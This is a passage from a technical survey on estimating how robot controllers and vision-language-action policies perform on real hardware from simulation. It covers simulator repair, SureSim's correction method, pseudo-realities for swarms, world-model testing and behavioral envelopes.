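At about the same time, Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar were working with Sony's four-legged AIBO robots, which teams programmed to play soccer. They thought none of the existing AIBO simulators accurately represented both the robot's appearance and its dynamics, so they developed their own. Their method, Back to Reality, combines three learning processes. One improves the controller in simulation, another improves it on the physical robot, and the third adjusts the simulator to reduce the difference between fitness values in simulation and in reality. They used it to develop walking and ball-kicking. Buckingham and Bongard report that the resulting gait was more than twice as fast as one developed by hand.

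Back to Reality needs only one number from each physical run, the fitness, whereas Bongard and Lipson needed a full record of the sensors. This makes it easier to use, but a single number gives little information about what went wrong. If the real robot walks 20 percent less distance than the simulated one, its feet may be slipping or its motors may be weaker than expected, and changing either property in the simulator could make the distances match. If the algorithm weakens the motors when slipping was the cause, the simulator may become less accurate for kicking. Using many different controllers reduces this risk, because the two changes will usually produce different simulated distances for some of them.

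Mouret and colleagues doubt that automatic repair can correct a simulator enough. For example, an algorithm that adjusts a rigid-body simulator is unlikely to discover a good model of fluids, however many runs it has. Their transferability approach avoids this problem because it only has to detect that the simulator is wrong. But a repaired simulator may let evolution use fast gaits that the transferability approach would reject. Repair therefore seems better if an engineer has a good idea of which properties are wrong, and the transferability approach seems better if nobody does.

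### Correcting a simulated success rate

All these methods help produce a controller that works. A tester who already has a learned policy usually wants to know how often it will succeed on the robot, and can estimate that without finding out why the simulator and the robot differ. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method that estimates the simulator's average error from a small number of physical runs and corrects for it.

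The tester sets up n randomly chosen scenes on the robot, builds a copy of each in the simulator, and runs the policy in both. The tester also runs the policy in N additional simulated scenes. The simplest version of the estimate is

estimate = (f′₁ + … + f′_N)/N + [(Y₁ − f₁) + … + (Yₙ − fₙ)]/n,

where Yᵢ is the result in scene i on the robot, fᵢ is the result in the simulated copy, and the f′ values are the results in the additional scenes. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The first part is the simulated success rate, and the second is the correction. The general technique is called prediction-powered inference, and scientists in other fields use it to combine many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements.

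Suppose a policy succeeds in 800 of 1,000 simulated scenes. The tester runs 50 other scenes both in simulation and on the robot, and the policy succeeds in 38 of them in simulation and 29 on the robot. The correction is (29 − 38)/50 = −0.18, so the estimated success rate on the robot is 0.80 − 0.18 = 0.62, or 62 percent. The 50 physical runs alone would have given 58 percent. The corrected estimate is higher because those 50 scenes were slightly harder than average, as their simulated success rate of 76 percent suggests.

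The precision depends on how often the two results agree scene by scene. If they agree in 39 of the 50 scenes, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, compared with 14 for the physical runs alone. The tester would have needed about 62 physical runs to get the same precision without the simulator. More simulated runs would barely help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 paired scenes.

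Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and added others from an existing library. One of the two policies had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, so most of the objects were new to it. The other was π0, a VLA they had fine-tuned on seven objects. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with partial credit for grasping the object. The table shows averages over many random selections of 60 paired results.

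| Policy | Mean score on robot | Mean score in paired simulations | Correlation | Variance of robot scores | Variance of differences | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.983 | 0.932 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

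For the tomato policy, each of the 60 results averaged five physical runs with the same object. Reaching the same precision on hardware alone would have taken about 80 objects, so the simulator saved roughly 100 of 400 runs. A team without a suitable simulator might still find it quicker to do the extra runs than to build one.

In the last row, the simulator's average was only five points too low, but using it saved no physical testing. The robot almost always succeeded, and the simulator's results did not predict which objects would cause the few failures. By contrast, a simulator that scored every scene exactly 30 points too low would be very useful, because testers could correct the whole error. The simulator helps only if the differences between the paired results vary less than the robot's results do, and testers can check this with a few pairs before running thousands of simulations.

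The statistical guarantee also requires the paired and additional scenes to come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this, because the additional objects came from a different collection. They removed unsuitable types of object, but with four starting positions, π0 still scored 0.772 in simulation on the additional objects, compared with 0.820 on copies of the real ones. This difference lowers the estimate for the robot from 0.825 to about 0.777. It may be due to chance, or the additional objects may be harder to pick up. If they are harder, the lower estimate applies to a harder test than the one run on the robot.

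SureSim selects its physical scenes at random, unlike the transferability approach, which deliberately tried unusual gaits. Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating future physical runs where the simulator is least accurate. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) already takes a similar approach, though without a simulator. After each trial, a surrogate model of the policy's performance helps select the next camera position, table height and object position, with a limit of 100 trials. Selecting trials this way can find weak spots sooner, but a plain average of the results would no longer estimate the overall success rate, because difficult conditions might be overrepresented.

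### Copying the test bench

R2S-Eval, a September 2026 method by Wang and colleagues, aims to make repeated physical trials unnecessary. To match the simulator to their test setup, the team copied the robot's geometry, joint limits and camera positions, and scanned most of the objects. They then replayed recorded human demonstrations in the simulator, sending the simulated robot the same joint commands that had worked on the real one. If a replay failed, the program moved the objects by up to a centimeter, turned them, and tried again, for up to eight attempts in all. About 98 percent of the 3,525 demonstrations eventually replayed successfully.

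The team trained each of the six VLAs once on the real demonstrations and once on the simulated ones. They ran the real-trained version 20 times per task on the robot and the simulation-trained version 200 times per task in the simulator. The success rates differed by 2.13 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the overall ranking of the six was the same.

This agreement is closer than one would expect even from a perfect simulator. With 20 independent physical runs per task, chance alone should produce an average difference of about nine points for the three stronger policies, but the average was 2.5. Spreading the starting positions evenly over the table, for example, would reduce the effect of chance. Still, other teams should not expect such a close match until someone has repeated the experiment.

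Besides measuring success rates, R2S-Eval uses a vision-language model to compare videos of the simulated runs and choose which of two policies moved more smoothly, made more progress and handled objects with suitable force. The model's choices matched the majority of three human judges about 92 percent of the time. Like progress scores, these comparisons can separate two policies that both fail, but they can't replace a success rate.

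In routine use, R2S-Eval requires no further physical trials, while repeating the team's hardware comparison would take 840. These counts exclude the work of building the simulator and recording demonstrations, although a team that trains policies for the robot needs demonstrations anyway. A new task would require new demonstrations.

In R2S-Eval, the simulator runs a counterpart trained on simulated data instead of the policy that controls the physical robot. A fault in the real policy's training, such as a mislabeled camera, would therefore not appear in the simulated results. R2S-Eval can help a team decide which VLA to train for its robot, but the team still has to test the trained policy before relying on it. SureSim runs the same policy in simulation and on the robot, so a fault like that would lower the robot's scores and change the correction.

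## Can a second simulator predict failure on the robot?

SureSim needs paired physical runs, and R2S-Eval needs a careful copy of one particular test bench. In *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* (2018), swarm robotics researchers Antoine Ligot and Mauro Birattari proposed a test that needs neither. It runs a controller in a second simulator that differs from the one used to design the controller. They call the second simulator a pseudo-reality because it stands in for the real world.

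Ligot and Birattari attribute the reality gap to overfitting, whereas roboticists often attribute it to the real world being more complex than any simulation. A machine learning model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training data, which makes it do worse on new data even if the new data are no harder. A controller can adapt to accidental features of its simulator in the same way. If this explains the reality gap, the controller should also do worse in a second simulator that is no more complex than the first.

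Some controllers overfit more than others, which can cause a rank inversion, where controller A beats controller B in simulation but loses to it on the robot. This causes more trouble than a uniform drop in scores, because if every controller lost 30 percent of its score on the robot, the simulator would still show which one to use.

### Building a pseudo-reality

Ligot and Birattari began with a rank inversion from earlier experiments on swarms of twenty e-pucks. EvoStick, a simple evolutionary method that produces neural networks, had beaten Vanilla in simulation but lost to it on the robots. Vanilla builds controllers from the twelve handwritten modules that Kuckling describes. Ligot and Birattari changed the simulator's noise settings by trial and error until they reproduced the inversion, with EvoStick beating Vanilla in the original simulator but losing to it in the altered one.

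The two simulators use the same program and differ only in these settings:

| Source of noise | Design simulator | Hand-picked pseudo-reality | Range for random pseudo-realities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Proximity sensors | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Light sensors | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 to 1.50 |
| Ground sensors | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Chance of failing to locate a neighbor | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.00 |

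The biggest change is to the light sensors. Their readings run from 0 to 1, so a random error of up to 0.9 in either direction hides most of the signal.

Settings chosen because they reproduce an inversion prove only that such settings exist. In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, Ligot and Birattari therefore added an experiment with pseudo-realities drawn at random from the ranges in the last column, and performance dropped again. Performance might also drop in a noisier simulator simply because the task is harder there. To check this, they designed controllers in each of the two fixed simulators and tested them in both. They report that performance dropped even when they could rule out greater complexity as the cause.

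### A test on 1,021 controllers

These experiments show that a second simulator can imitate the reality gap, but a tester needs to know whether it predicts results on robots. In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, with their scores on swarms of e-puck robots. Eighteen design methods had produced the controllers for 45 missions, such as gathering on one of two black patches or carrying imaginary items to a nest.

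They predicted each controller's robot score in three ways: from its score in the design simulator, in the hand-picked pseudo-reality, and in one pseudo-reality drawn at random. They judged the predictions by three measures. The first is the error for a single controller:

error = ((predicted score − robot score) / robot score)².

Pairwise choice measures how often a predictor picks the controller that did better on the robots, over 43,520 pairs from the same study. Regret measures how much a wrong choice costs:

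regret = (robot score of the better controller − robot score of the chosen one) / robot score of the better controller.

If the better controller scores 20 and the predictor chooses one that scores 15, the regret is 0.25. A correct choice has a regret of zero.

| Predictor | Median error | Better controller picked | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design simulator | 1.0 | 47% | 0.26 |
| Hand-picked pseudo-reality | 0.26 | 54% | 0.22 |
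| One random pseudo-reality | 0.41 | 51% | 0.24 |

A simulator that predicted twice the robot score would have an error of 1.0. The typical prediction from the hand-picked pseudo-reality was off by about half of the robot score, and from the random one by nearly two-thirds. Both were clearly better than the design simulator, but still poor. None of the three was much better than chance at choosing between two controllers.

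A predictor can forecast scores more accurately and still rank controllers poorly, because ranking depends only on which prediction is higher. Suppose a robot swarm collects 10 items with one controller and 12 with another. If the design simulator predicts 24 and 22, its squared relative errors are 1.96 and 0.69. If a pseudo-reality predicts 12 and 11, its errors are 0.04 and 0.007, but it still ranks the worse controller higher. Conversely, a simulator that doubled every score would have an error of 1.0 for every controller but rank them all correctly.

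The robot scores also limit how well any predictor can do. Most controllers ran on the robots only once, so luck largely decided which of two similar controllers scored higher. This would pull a good predictor down toward 50 percent, but not below it. Ties may explain part of the design simulator's 47 percent, because missions scored by counting robots or round trips can easily end in equal scores.

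### Evolved networks and handwritten modules

Families of controllers differed greatly, which the overall figures don't show. About half of the 1,021 controllers were evolved neural networks. Most of the others were modular, like Vanilla's, and humans designed the rest.

| Predictor | Median error, evolved | Median error, modular | Median error, human | Correct picks, same family | Correct picks, different families |
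|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design simulator | almost 26 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 45.1% | 51.0% |
| Hand-picked pseudo-reality | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 46.0% | 67.3% |
| One random pseudo-reality | 1.58 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 44.9% | 60.4% |

An error of 26 means the design simulator typically predicted about six times the score an evolved network achieved on the robots. For modular and human-made controllers, its predictions were off by only about 30 percent, and a second simulator's were hardly more accurate.

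The pseudo-realities helped to choose between two controllers only when they came from different families. They showed that the evolved networks were fragile, but not which one would do best on the robots. A developer who had read the earlier studies would already have known to be wary of evolved networks.

Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) found the same contrast in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*. They ran nine evolutionary methods, from EvoStick to some of the most advanced available, ten times on each of five missions, and tested the resulting networks on twenty e-pucks. For comparison, they included Chocolate, an improved version of Vanilla, and a program that made the robots wander at random.

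In simulation, the evolved networks did about as well as Chocolate's controllers, and sometimes better. On the robots, they did significantly worse than Chocolate's and only slightly better than random wandering. The small differences among the nine methods in simulation disappeared on the robots. All the methods had used noise and varied starting positions during design, so these standard precautions were not enough to prevent the drop in performance.

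Hasselmann and colleagues attribute Chocolate's success to its limited choice of behaviors. It can only combine and tune twelve modules, so it has fewer ways to exploit the simulator than evolution has with a network of 50 or more adjustable weights. This explanation is plausible, but the 2022 results don't independently support it, because the 2022 collection draws on the same experiment. That experiment produced 450 evolved networks, and the collection contains about 500.

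Random wandering scored nearly the same in simulation as on the robots. Hasselmann and colleagues conclude that the simulator is reasonably accurate and that the drop in performance comes from optimizing controllers in it. But the simulator was least accurate when robots crowded together. Simulated robots slid past each other and along the walls, while real ones got stuck. Robots that wander at random tend to spread out, so they are only a weak test of how the simulator handles crowds.

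### Different, but no more realistic

The hand-picked pseudo-reality predicts robot scores better than the design simulator does. To test whether it is also more accurate, and therefore a better place to design controllers, Ligot and Birattari designed 80 new controllers with EvoStick and Chocolate, half in each simulator, and ran each one on twenty e-pucks. EvoStick's controllers lost 81 percent of their simulated performance when designed in the original simulator and 86 percent when designed in the pseudo-reality. Chocolate's lost 29 and 25 percent, respectively.

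Changing the design simulator therefore made no clear difference. The pseudo-reality had predicted better because the controllers had not evolved in it, and it lost that advantage once they did. This is good evidence for overfitting, but accuracy still matters, because a perfect simulator would contain no false features for a controller to exploit.

Like Jakobi's randomization, the method misses flaws in any part of the simulator that nobody thinks to vary. Both simulators model friction the same way, so a controller that relies on sliding along walls would pass in both and fail on the robots. Ligot and Birattari suggest varying other parameters and the structure of the simulation.

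They also tested each controller in several random pseudo-realities and took the median score. With 50 pseudo-realities, the median error fell from 0.41 to about 0.30, still no better than with the hand-picked one. The share of correct choices peaked at 53.4 percent with 30 or 50 pseudo-realities and was lower with 500. How much a pseudo-reality differed from the design simulator had almost no correlation with how well it predicted, so these results provide no simple rule for choosing one.

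Ligot and Birattari propose using a pseudo-reality to discard weak controllers before running them on a robot. They do not expect simulation to replace physical tests. As with domain randomization, failing in the pseudo-reality is better evidence that a controller will fail on the robot than passing is that it will work.

### Do simulators rank VLAs correctly?

Many VLAs learn mostly from demonstrations on physical robots. Such a policy has had no chance to exploit a simulator's errors, so any simulator can serve as the second simulator. Results in simulation can still be misleading, for instance if the simulated images don't look like the camera images in the demonstrations.

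SIMPLER, which Xuanlin Li and colleagues released in 2024, was an early set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained only on real data. Li and colleagues identified two main obstacles, differences in how a scene looks and differences in how the robot responds to commands, and built scenes in which simulated results correlated with real ones. They also introduced a measure of ranking errors called mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, the tester finds the other policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and notes the largest real difference in success rate among those pairs. MMRV is the average of these differences. If three policies succeed 60, 55 and 20 percent of the time on the robot and the simulator swaps only the first two, MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3, or about 0.03. Swapping the first and last, a much more serious mistake, would raise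 it to about 0.38.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares SIMPLER with two newer simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM. The researchers tested five VLAs on nine tabletop tasks, in 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 runs on a physical robot. They varied the scene's appearance, the object layout, the instruction's wording, or the object the robot had to handle. The table shows the rank correlation between each simulator's ranking of the five VLAs and their ranking on the robot. It is 1 if the rankings match, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other.

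| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

No simulator was reliable for every kind of change. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one perfectly when the wording changed, but was unrelated to it when the appearance changed. A developer could not have known this without the physical runs.

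The comparison is also less precise than it looks in the table. With only five policies, a random ranking would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time. The ranking on the physical robot is uncertain too. Each policy had only about 45 physical runs for each type of change, so a difference of less than about 20 points between two policies could easily be due to chance. The results give more reason to doubt all three simulators than to pick one as the best.

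On the physical robot, new objects lowered success the most, followed by new layouts and then changes in appearance. REALM reproduced this order. In VLA-Arena, new layouts lowered success by far the most, so a developer who relied on it might have collected demonstrations with more layouts when the policy needed demonstrations with more objects.

A little extra training in REALM before the test raised the policies' average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulated pattern of weaknesses matched the real one less well than with no extra training, perhaps because the policies had begun to overfit to the simulator. The researchers identified the best number by comparing simulated results with physical runs, so another team could not assume that ten is right for its own robot. The extra training also changes the policy, so the simulated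 test no longer measures the exact policy that will run on the robot.

Simulators built to match a particular setup have done better in small tests. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructed two tasks in simulation, and the simulator ranked three types of policy correctly on both. The simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low, but paired physical trials could correct this error.

### One policy on many tasks

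Some reported correlations compare tasks rather than policies. *X2Real Technical Report* (X Square Robot, 2026) describes a benchmark of 44 simulated tasks and reports a correlation of 0.84 with real results. The company ran one policy, trained only on real data, on eight real tasks and their simulated copies, and compared how far it progressed on each. The correlation for success rates was 0.74. These figures measure whether tasks that are hard for the policy on the robot are also hard for it in simulation. Because only one policy was tested, they do not show whether better policies also score higher in simulation.

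The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.96 on the five easier tasks, but the simulator was much less accurate on the three that required precision. The real robot put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70 percent of its runs, while the simulated one never did. In simulation, the first attempt often folded the legs of the glasses, and the policy could not recover.

Success rates can also be similar in simulation and on the robot when the behavior differs. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in every real run and in 80 percent of the simulated ones. The real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, but the simulated robot needed ten tries in the run that the company describes. The company saw repeated attempts in nearly every simulated run, so a stricter time limit could have turned many of the simulated successes into failures.

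### Video models as test worlds

Building a conventional simulator is a lot of work because someone has to model every object and its physics. A learned world model is instead a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each action. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, made one by fine-tuning the company's video generator, Veo 2, on recordings of robots. The model starts with one real image from each of the robot's four cameras. The policy outputs the next movements, the model generates the images that should follow, and those images become the policy's next input. After eight seconds of video, a person judges whether the task succeeded.

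The team compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 physical trials of eight versions of a VLA on five tasks. In familiar scenes, the model ranked the versions accurately, although the success rates it predicted were too low. The team then used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects or change the background, and rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables. For the strongest version, the model correctly predicted that the success rate would fall least with extra objects on the table, more with a new background, and most with an unfamiliar object to handle. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but it is based on only four conditions.

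A world model also lets testers try scenes that would be dangerous to set up. When the team told the policy to grab a red block quickly, the generated video showed the gripper touching a person's hand. When they told it to close a laptop, the video showed it doing so with scissors still inside. The team reproduced both failures with real props. Finding hazards doesn't require the model to predict success rates accurately, as long as someone confirms each hazard. The two examples do not show how many hazards the model would miss.

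The model sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere, and it has trouble with contact, especially with small objects. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes similar errors in another world model, where objects may disintegrate or change shape once the robot touches them. *RoboWorld* used a vision-language model instead of a person to judge the videos, which occasionally led to a video being labeled a success when nothing in the scene had changed.

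Other world models predict too many successes, unlike the one based on Veo. A model trained mainly on successful demonstrations has seen few missed grasps, so it may show the object rising with the gripper anyway. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured this effect with four VLAs on three two-armed tasks. For ordinary world models, the predictions roughly followed the line

predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087.

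A policy with a 10 percent success rate would therefore appear to succeed about 18 percent of the time, and one with a 90 percent rate about 91 percent. Weak policies gain the most, so the differences between policies shrink and become harder to detect. The researchers' own model, trained to follow the robot's actions more faithfully, reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *GroundedDream* (2026) found the same bias in favor of weaker policies in two other world models. Both studies measured "actual" success in a conventional simulator, so neither shows how well the predictions would match a physical robot.

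The highest correlation with physical robots comes from an easier test. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared a world model's predictions with real results for six policies, in 90 matched sessions each, and found a correlation of 0.983. But the model received all the actions the policy had produced in each session and only had to predict their outcome. In the Veo tests, the policy had to react to generated images, so an early mistake in the video could change everything that followed. A recorded sequence of actions may also reveal the outcome. If the arm goes back for a second grasp, the first one probably failed.

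*WorldFailBench* (2026) argues that even if a world model predicts outcomes accurately, it may not reproduce how a policy fails, or at which stage. A developer who wants to fix a policy needs that information more than a success rate.

Developers also use world models to train policies, which raises the problem Ligot and Birattari studied again. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy trained inside a world model optimizes against the model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that objects rise after missed grasps, the policy can learn to miss. A test in the same model would count those misses as successes, so developers need to test in at least a different world model, preferably one trained on different recordings.

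## How were the limits of a behavior found?

A success rate averages over the tested conditions, so it doesn't show where the controller stops working. If a robot succeeds in 95 percent of its trials, its failures may be scattered, or they may all occur in narrow corridors or in dim light. To find out which, a tester has to estimate the behavioral envelope, the range of conditions in which the controller works.

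Let c be a list of conditions, such as a corridor width, a lighting level and a starting position, and let S(c) be the probability that the controller succeeds in a trial under those conditions. For a required success rate p, the envelope is

E(p) = {c : S(c) ≥ p},

the set of all conditions under which the controller succeeds at least that often. The tester chooses p, the conditions to list, and what counts as success, including the time limit. A stricter choice of p can only shrink the envelope.

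Testers cannot observe S(c) directly, so they sample some conditions and run several trials under each. For p = 0.95, a tester needs 59 successes in a row to place one condition inside the envelope with 95 percent confidence. With fewer trials, the condition usually stays undecided. The tester must also make assumptions about the conditions between those sampled.

Researchers have called the range of conditions in which a behavior works its robustness, generalization or operational envelope, and they have seldom measured the full range. Pinville, Koos and colleagues (2011), in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, use "robustness" for tolerance of small changes and "generalisation" for success in conditions that may be very different, such as an arena twice the size. They list 12 papers on evolved controllers published from 1995 to 2011. Six of these evaluated controllers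 under only one set of conditions during evolution, and none used more than ten. Some researchers also tested the final controller under other conditions, but usually only a few.

### Two partial envelopes

Jakobi published enough detail about the T-maze and gantry experiments to work out a small part of the range of conditions in which each controller worked. The T-maze controller, which evolved in corridors 13 to 23 cm wide, passed all 20 physical trials at each of three widths: 11, 18 and 23 cm.

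At 95 percent confidence, twenty successes in a row rule out a failure rate above about 14 percent. All three widths are therefore within the envelope if the required success rate is 85 percent, but there were too few trials to decide about any of them if it is 95 percent.

The tests also did not find the narrowest or widest corridor the robot could handle. The robot is 5.8 cm across, so the lower limit must be between that and 11 cm. Nobody tested a corridor wider than 23 cm, where sensor range may set the limit. The sensors reach about 8 cm, so a robot in the middle of a 23 cm corridor is already just out of range of both walls. In a much wider corridor, it would have to drive farther without detecting a wall.

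In the 200 gantry trials, Jakobi rotated through four starting positions, so each position had 25 trials with the triangle on the left and 25 with it on the right. All three failures with the triangle on the left came from the position farthest from it. The success rate in the left-side trials was 97 percent overall, but 88 percent (22 of 25) from that position and 100 percent from the other three.

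With only 25 trials, the 95 percent interval for the success rate from the weak position runs from about 69 to 97 percent. If failures were equally likely from all four positions, all three failures would come from the same position about 6 percent of the time. The robot's behavior is better evidence of a real weakness, because in all three failures it turned past the triangle without locking on to it and kept spinning. Jakobi thought it would almost certainly have reached the triangle with more time, so a longer time limit might have brought this position into the envelope.

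The four starting positions were also the ones used in evolution, so the 200 trials provide good evidence about eight familiar arrangements but none about a fifth starting position. The T-maze experiment had fewer trials but included a condition outside the range used in evolution.

### A circuit that depended on its chip

One of the more detailed measurements of an evolved system's limits comes from electronics. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured a block of 100 logic cells. The circuit had no clock to time the tones, and its cells reacted in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster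 than the tones repeated.

Every candidate ran for five seconds on the physical chip, so evolution could use anything the chip did, including effects that a digital logic simulator would leave out. The experiment took two to three weeks. The final circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, with a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 volts for the other.

Thompson then fixed the outputs of individual cells at constant values and found that only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the circuit's output, yet the circuit worked less well when their outputs were fixed. Thompson suggests that they affected neighboring cells through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit had evolved to depend on physical effects that digital designers deliberately ignore.

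The circuit's behavior also depended on temperature. During evolution the chip's case stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2°C, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43.0°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. At both temperatures, the output for one of the two tones was no longer steady. The lower limit for perfect operation was therefore between 23.5 and 26.2°C, and the upper limit between 36.2 and 43.0°C. More measurements could have narrowed both ranges.

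When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the final population was almost perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. But when he moved this new population back to the original position, its best circuit got worse too. Evolution could quickly adapt a circuit to either position, but selection in one position did not favor circuits that worked in both.

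The obvious remedy was to make the range of conditions part of the fitness test, as Thompson (1998) did in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*. According to Gordon and Bentley's *On Evolvable Hardware*, Thompson listed the conditions that affected the tone circuit: temperature, power supply, variations in chip manufacture, packaging, electronic surroundings, the load on the output, and position on the chip. The required range of these conditions was the "operational envelope". Thompson then continued to evolve the old population on five FPGAs kept at the limits of the envelope.

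Gordon and Bentley report that some robustness evolved in four out of five cases. This is encouraging, because a circuit selected at a few extremes of the envelope was not guaranteed to work elsewhere in it. But Thompson's envelope is a requirement set in advance, whereas E(p) describes what a controller can actually do, so a tester still has to check how much of the required envelope lies inside E(p).

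Newer chips still differ from one another. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded the same hand-designed oscillator onto four newer FPGAs of the same model, in the same room conditions. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6 percent. Robots of the same model also differ in their sensors, motors and wear. If all the trials used the same robot, they did not test how the behavior varied between robots.

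### Why testers cannot cover every condition

Thompson's list had seven conditions. If each had only a low and a high limit, there would be 2⁷ = 128 combinations of limits, and five chips can be tested under at most five of them at once. In general, k conditions with m values each give mᵏ combinations.

Seven conditions with five values each give 78,125 combinations. Testing each one 59 times would take 4.6 million trials. At two minutes per trial, one robot would need more than 17 years of nonstop work, and adding an eighth condition would multiply that by five. Gordon and Bentley give a more extreme example, a circuit with 80 inputs that can each be on or off. Testing every combination at a million per second would take about 38 billion years.

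Varying one condition at a time requires far fewer trials. With seven conditions, the tester needs the normal setup and four changes to each condition, or 29 setups. At 59 trials each, that takes about 57 hours. But this method misses failures that occur only when two conditions change together. A robot might find a dark cup in bright light and a white cup in dim light, but miss a dark cup in dim light.

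Another option is to draw a random combination for every trial. This gives a good estimate of the average success rate, and the number of trials needed does not grow with the number of conditions. But random trials can easily miss a small region of failure. If a robot always fails in one-thousandth of the possible combinations, 300 random trials have a 74 percent chance of missing that region.

Testers therefore have to assume something about the combinations they skip, usually that similar conditions produce similar results. This is reasonable for temperature, since the tone circuit's response shifted gradually as the chip warmed up, but not for arithmetic. Gordon and Bentley describe how Miller and Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, using only part of the multiplication table in the fitness tests. The evolved circuits did not work for the whole table,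 even when each generation was tested on a new random part of it.

A change in conditions can affect a robot gradually or abruptly. Slightly dimmer light usually makes a camera image only slightly worse. But a Didabot pushes a cube that fits between its two sensors and turns away from one just wide enough to trigger a sensor. Testing a much smaller cube and a much larger one would show that the limit lies between their widths, but not exactly where.

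### Predicting success in untried conditions

Pinville and colleagues wanted evolution to favor controllers with wide envelopes without having to test every controller under many conditions. They call a particular setting of all the conditions a context. Their measure of generalization is

G = F(c₁) + F(c₂) + … + F(cₙ),

where F(cᵢ) is the controller's fitness in context i. If F is 1 for success and 0 for failure, G is the number of contexts in which the controller succeeded. This measures how much of the sample lies inside the envelope, but not which part. Two controllers could both succeed in 150 of 180 contexts and fail in completely different ones.

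ProGAb estimates G from a controller's behavior in a single context. In each generation, every controller runs in that context. One controller that behaves differently from those already tested then runs in a larger validation set, which gives its exact G. For the others, a surrogate model estimates G from their behavior in the first context, using the same formula that the transferability approach uses to estimate disparity. Selection favors high fitness in the first context, high estimated G, and unusual behavior.

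In the first experiment, a simulated robot received two signals in sequence and then had to choose an arm of a T-maze. The contexts differed in maze size and in the robot's starting position and direction. Pinville and colleagues gave five methods about 3.8 million evaluations each and ran each method 20 times. A run succeeded if its best controller solved at least 150 of the 180 validation contexts.

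| Method | Contexts per controller | Generations | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed context | 1 | 19,000 | 0 |
| Every validation context | 180 | 110 | 1 |
| Ten fixed contexts | 10 | 1,900 | 6 |
| Ten contexts redrawn each generation | 10 | 1,900 | 12 |
| ProGAb | 1, plus 180 for one controller per generation | 10,000 | 14 |

Controllers evolved in one context mastered it quickly but typically solved only 3 of the 180 validation contexts. Testing every controller in all 180 did little better, because it used up the budget after 110 generations. Pinville and colleagues based another method on Jakobi's work, redrawing the contexts each generation. ProGAb had only two more successful runs than this method. Its main advantage was speed, since its successful runs typically needed about a third as many evaluations.

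The best ProGAb controllers typically solved 170 of the validation contexts and 150 of 180 others set aside for a final test. That difference could be due to chance. However, the final test was not very demanding, because its mazes covered the same range of sizes as before and its starting positions varied only half as much.

A second experiment, in which a simulated robot collected balls in an arena, had a harder final test. The 30 validation contexts used one arena size, one starting direction and two starting positions. The 600 test contexts used a larger arena, four directions and ten positions. Controllers evolved with redrawn contexts collected a median of 2.13 of the four balls in the validation contexts but only 0.74 in the test contexts. For ProGAb, the medians were 2.63 and 2.23. In this experiment, at least, drawing new contexts from a narrow set did not prepare the controllers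 for conditions outside it.

As with the transferability approach, the surrogate model can't distinguish controllers that behave alike in the first context, even if one would fail in every larger arena. All these results come from a simple simulator without friction or slipping, so they don't show how far the envelopes would extend on a physical robot.

### Maps of what a robot can do

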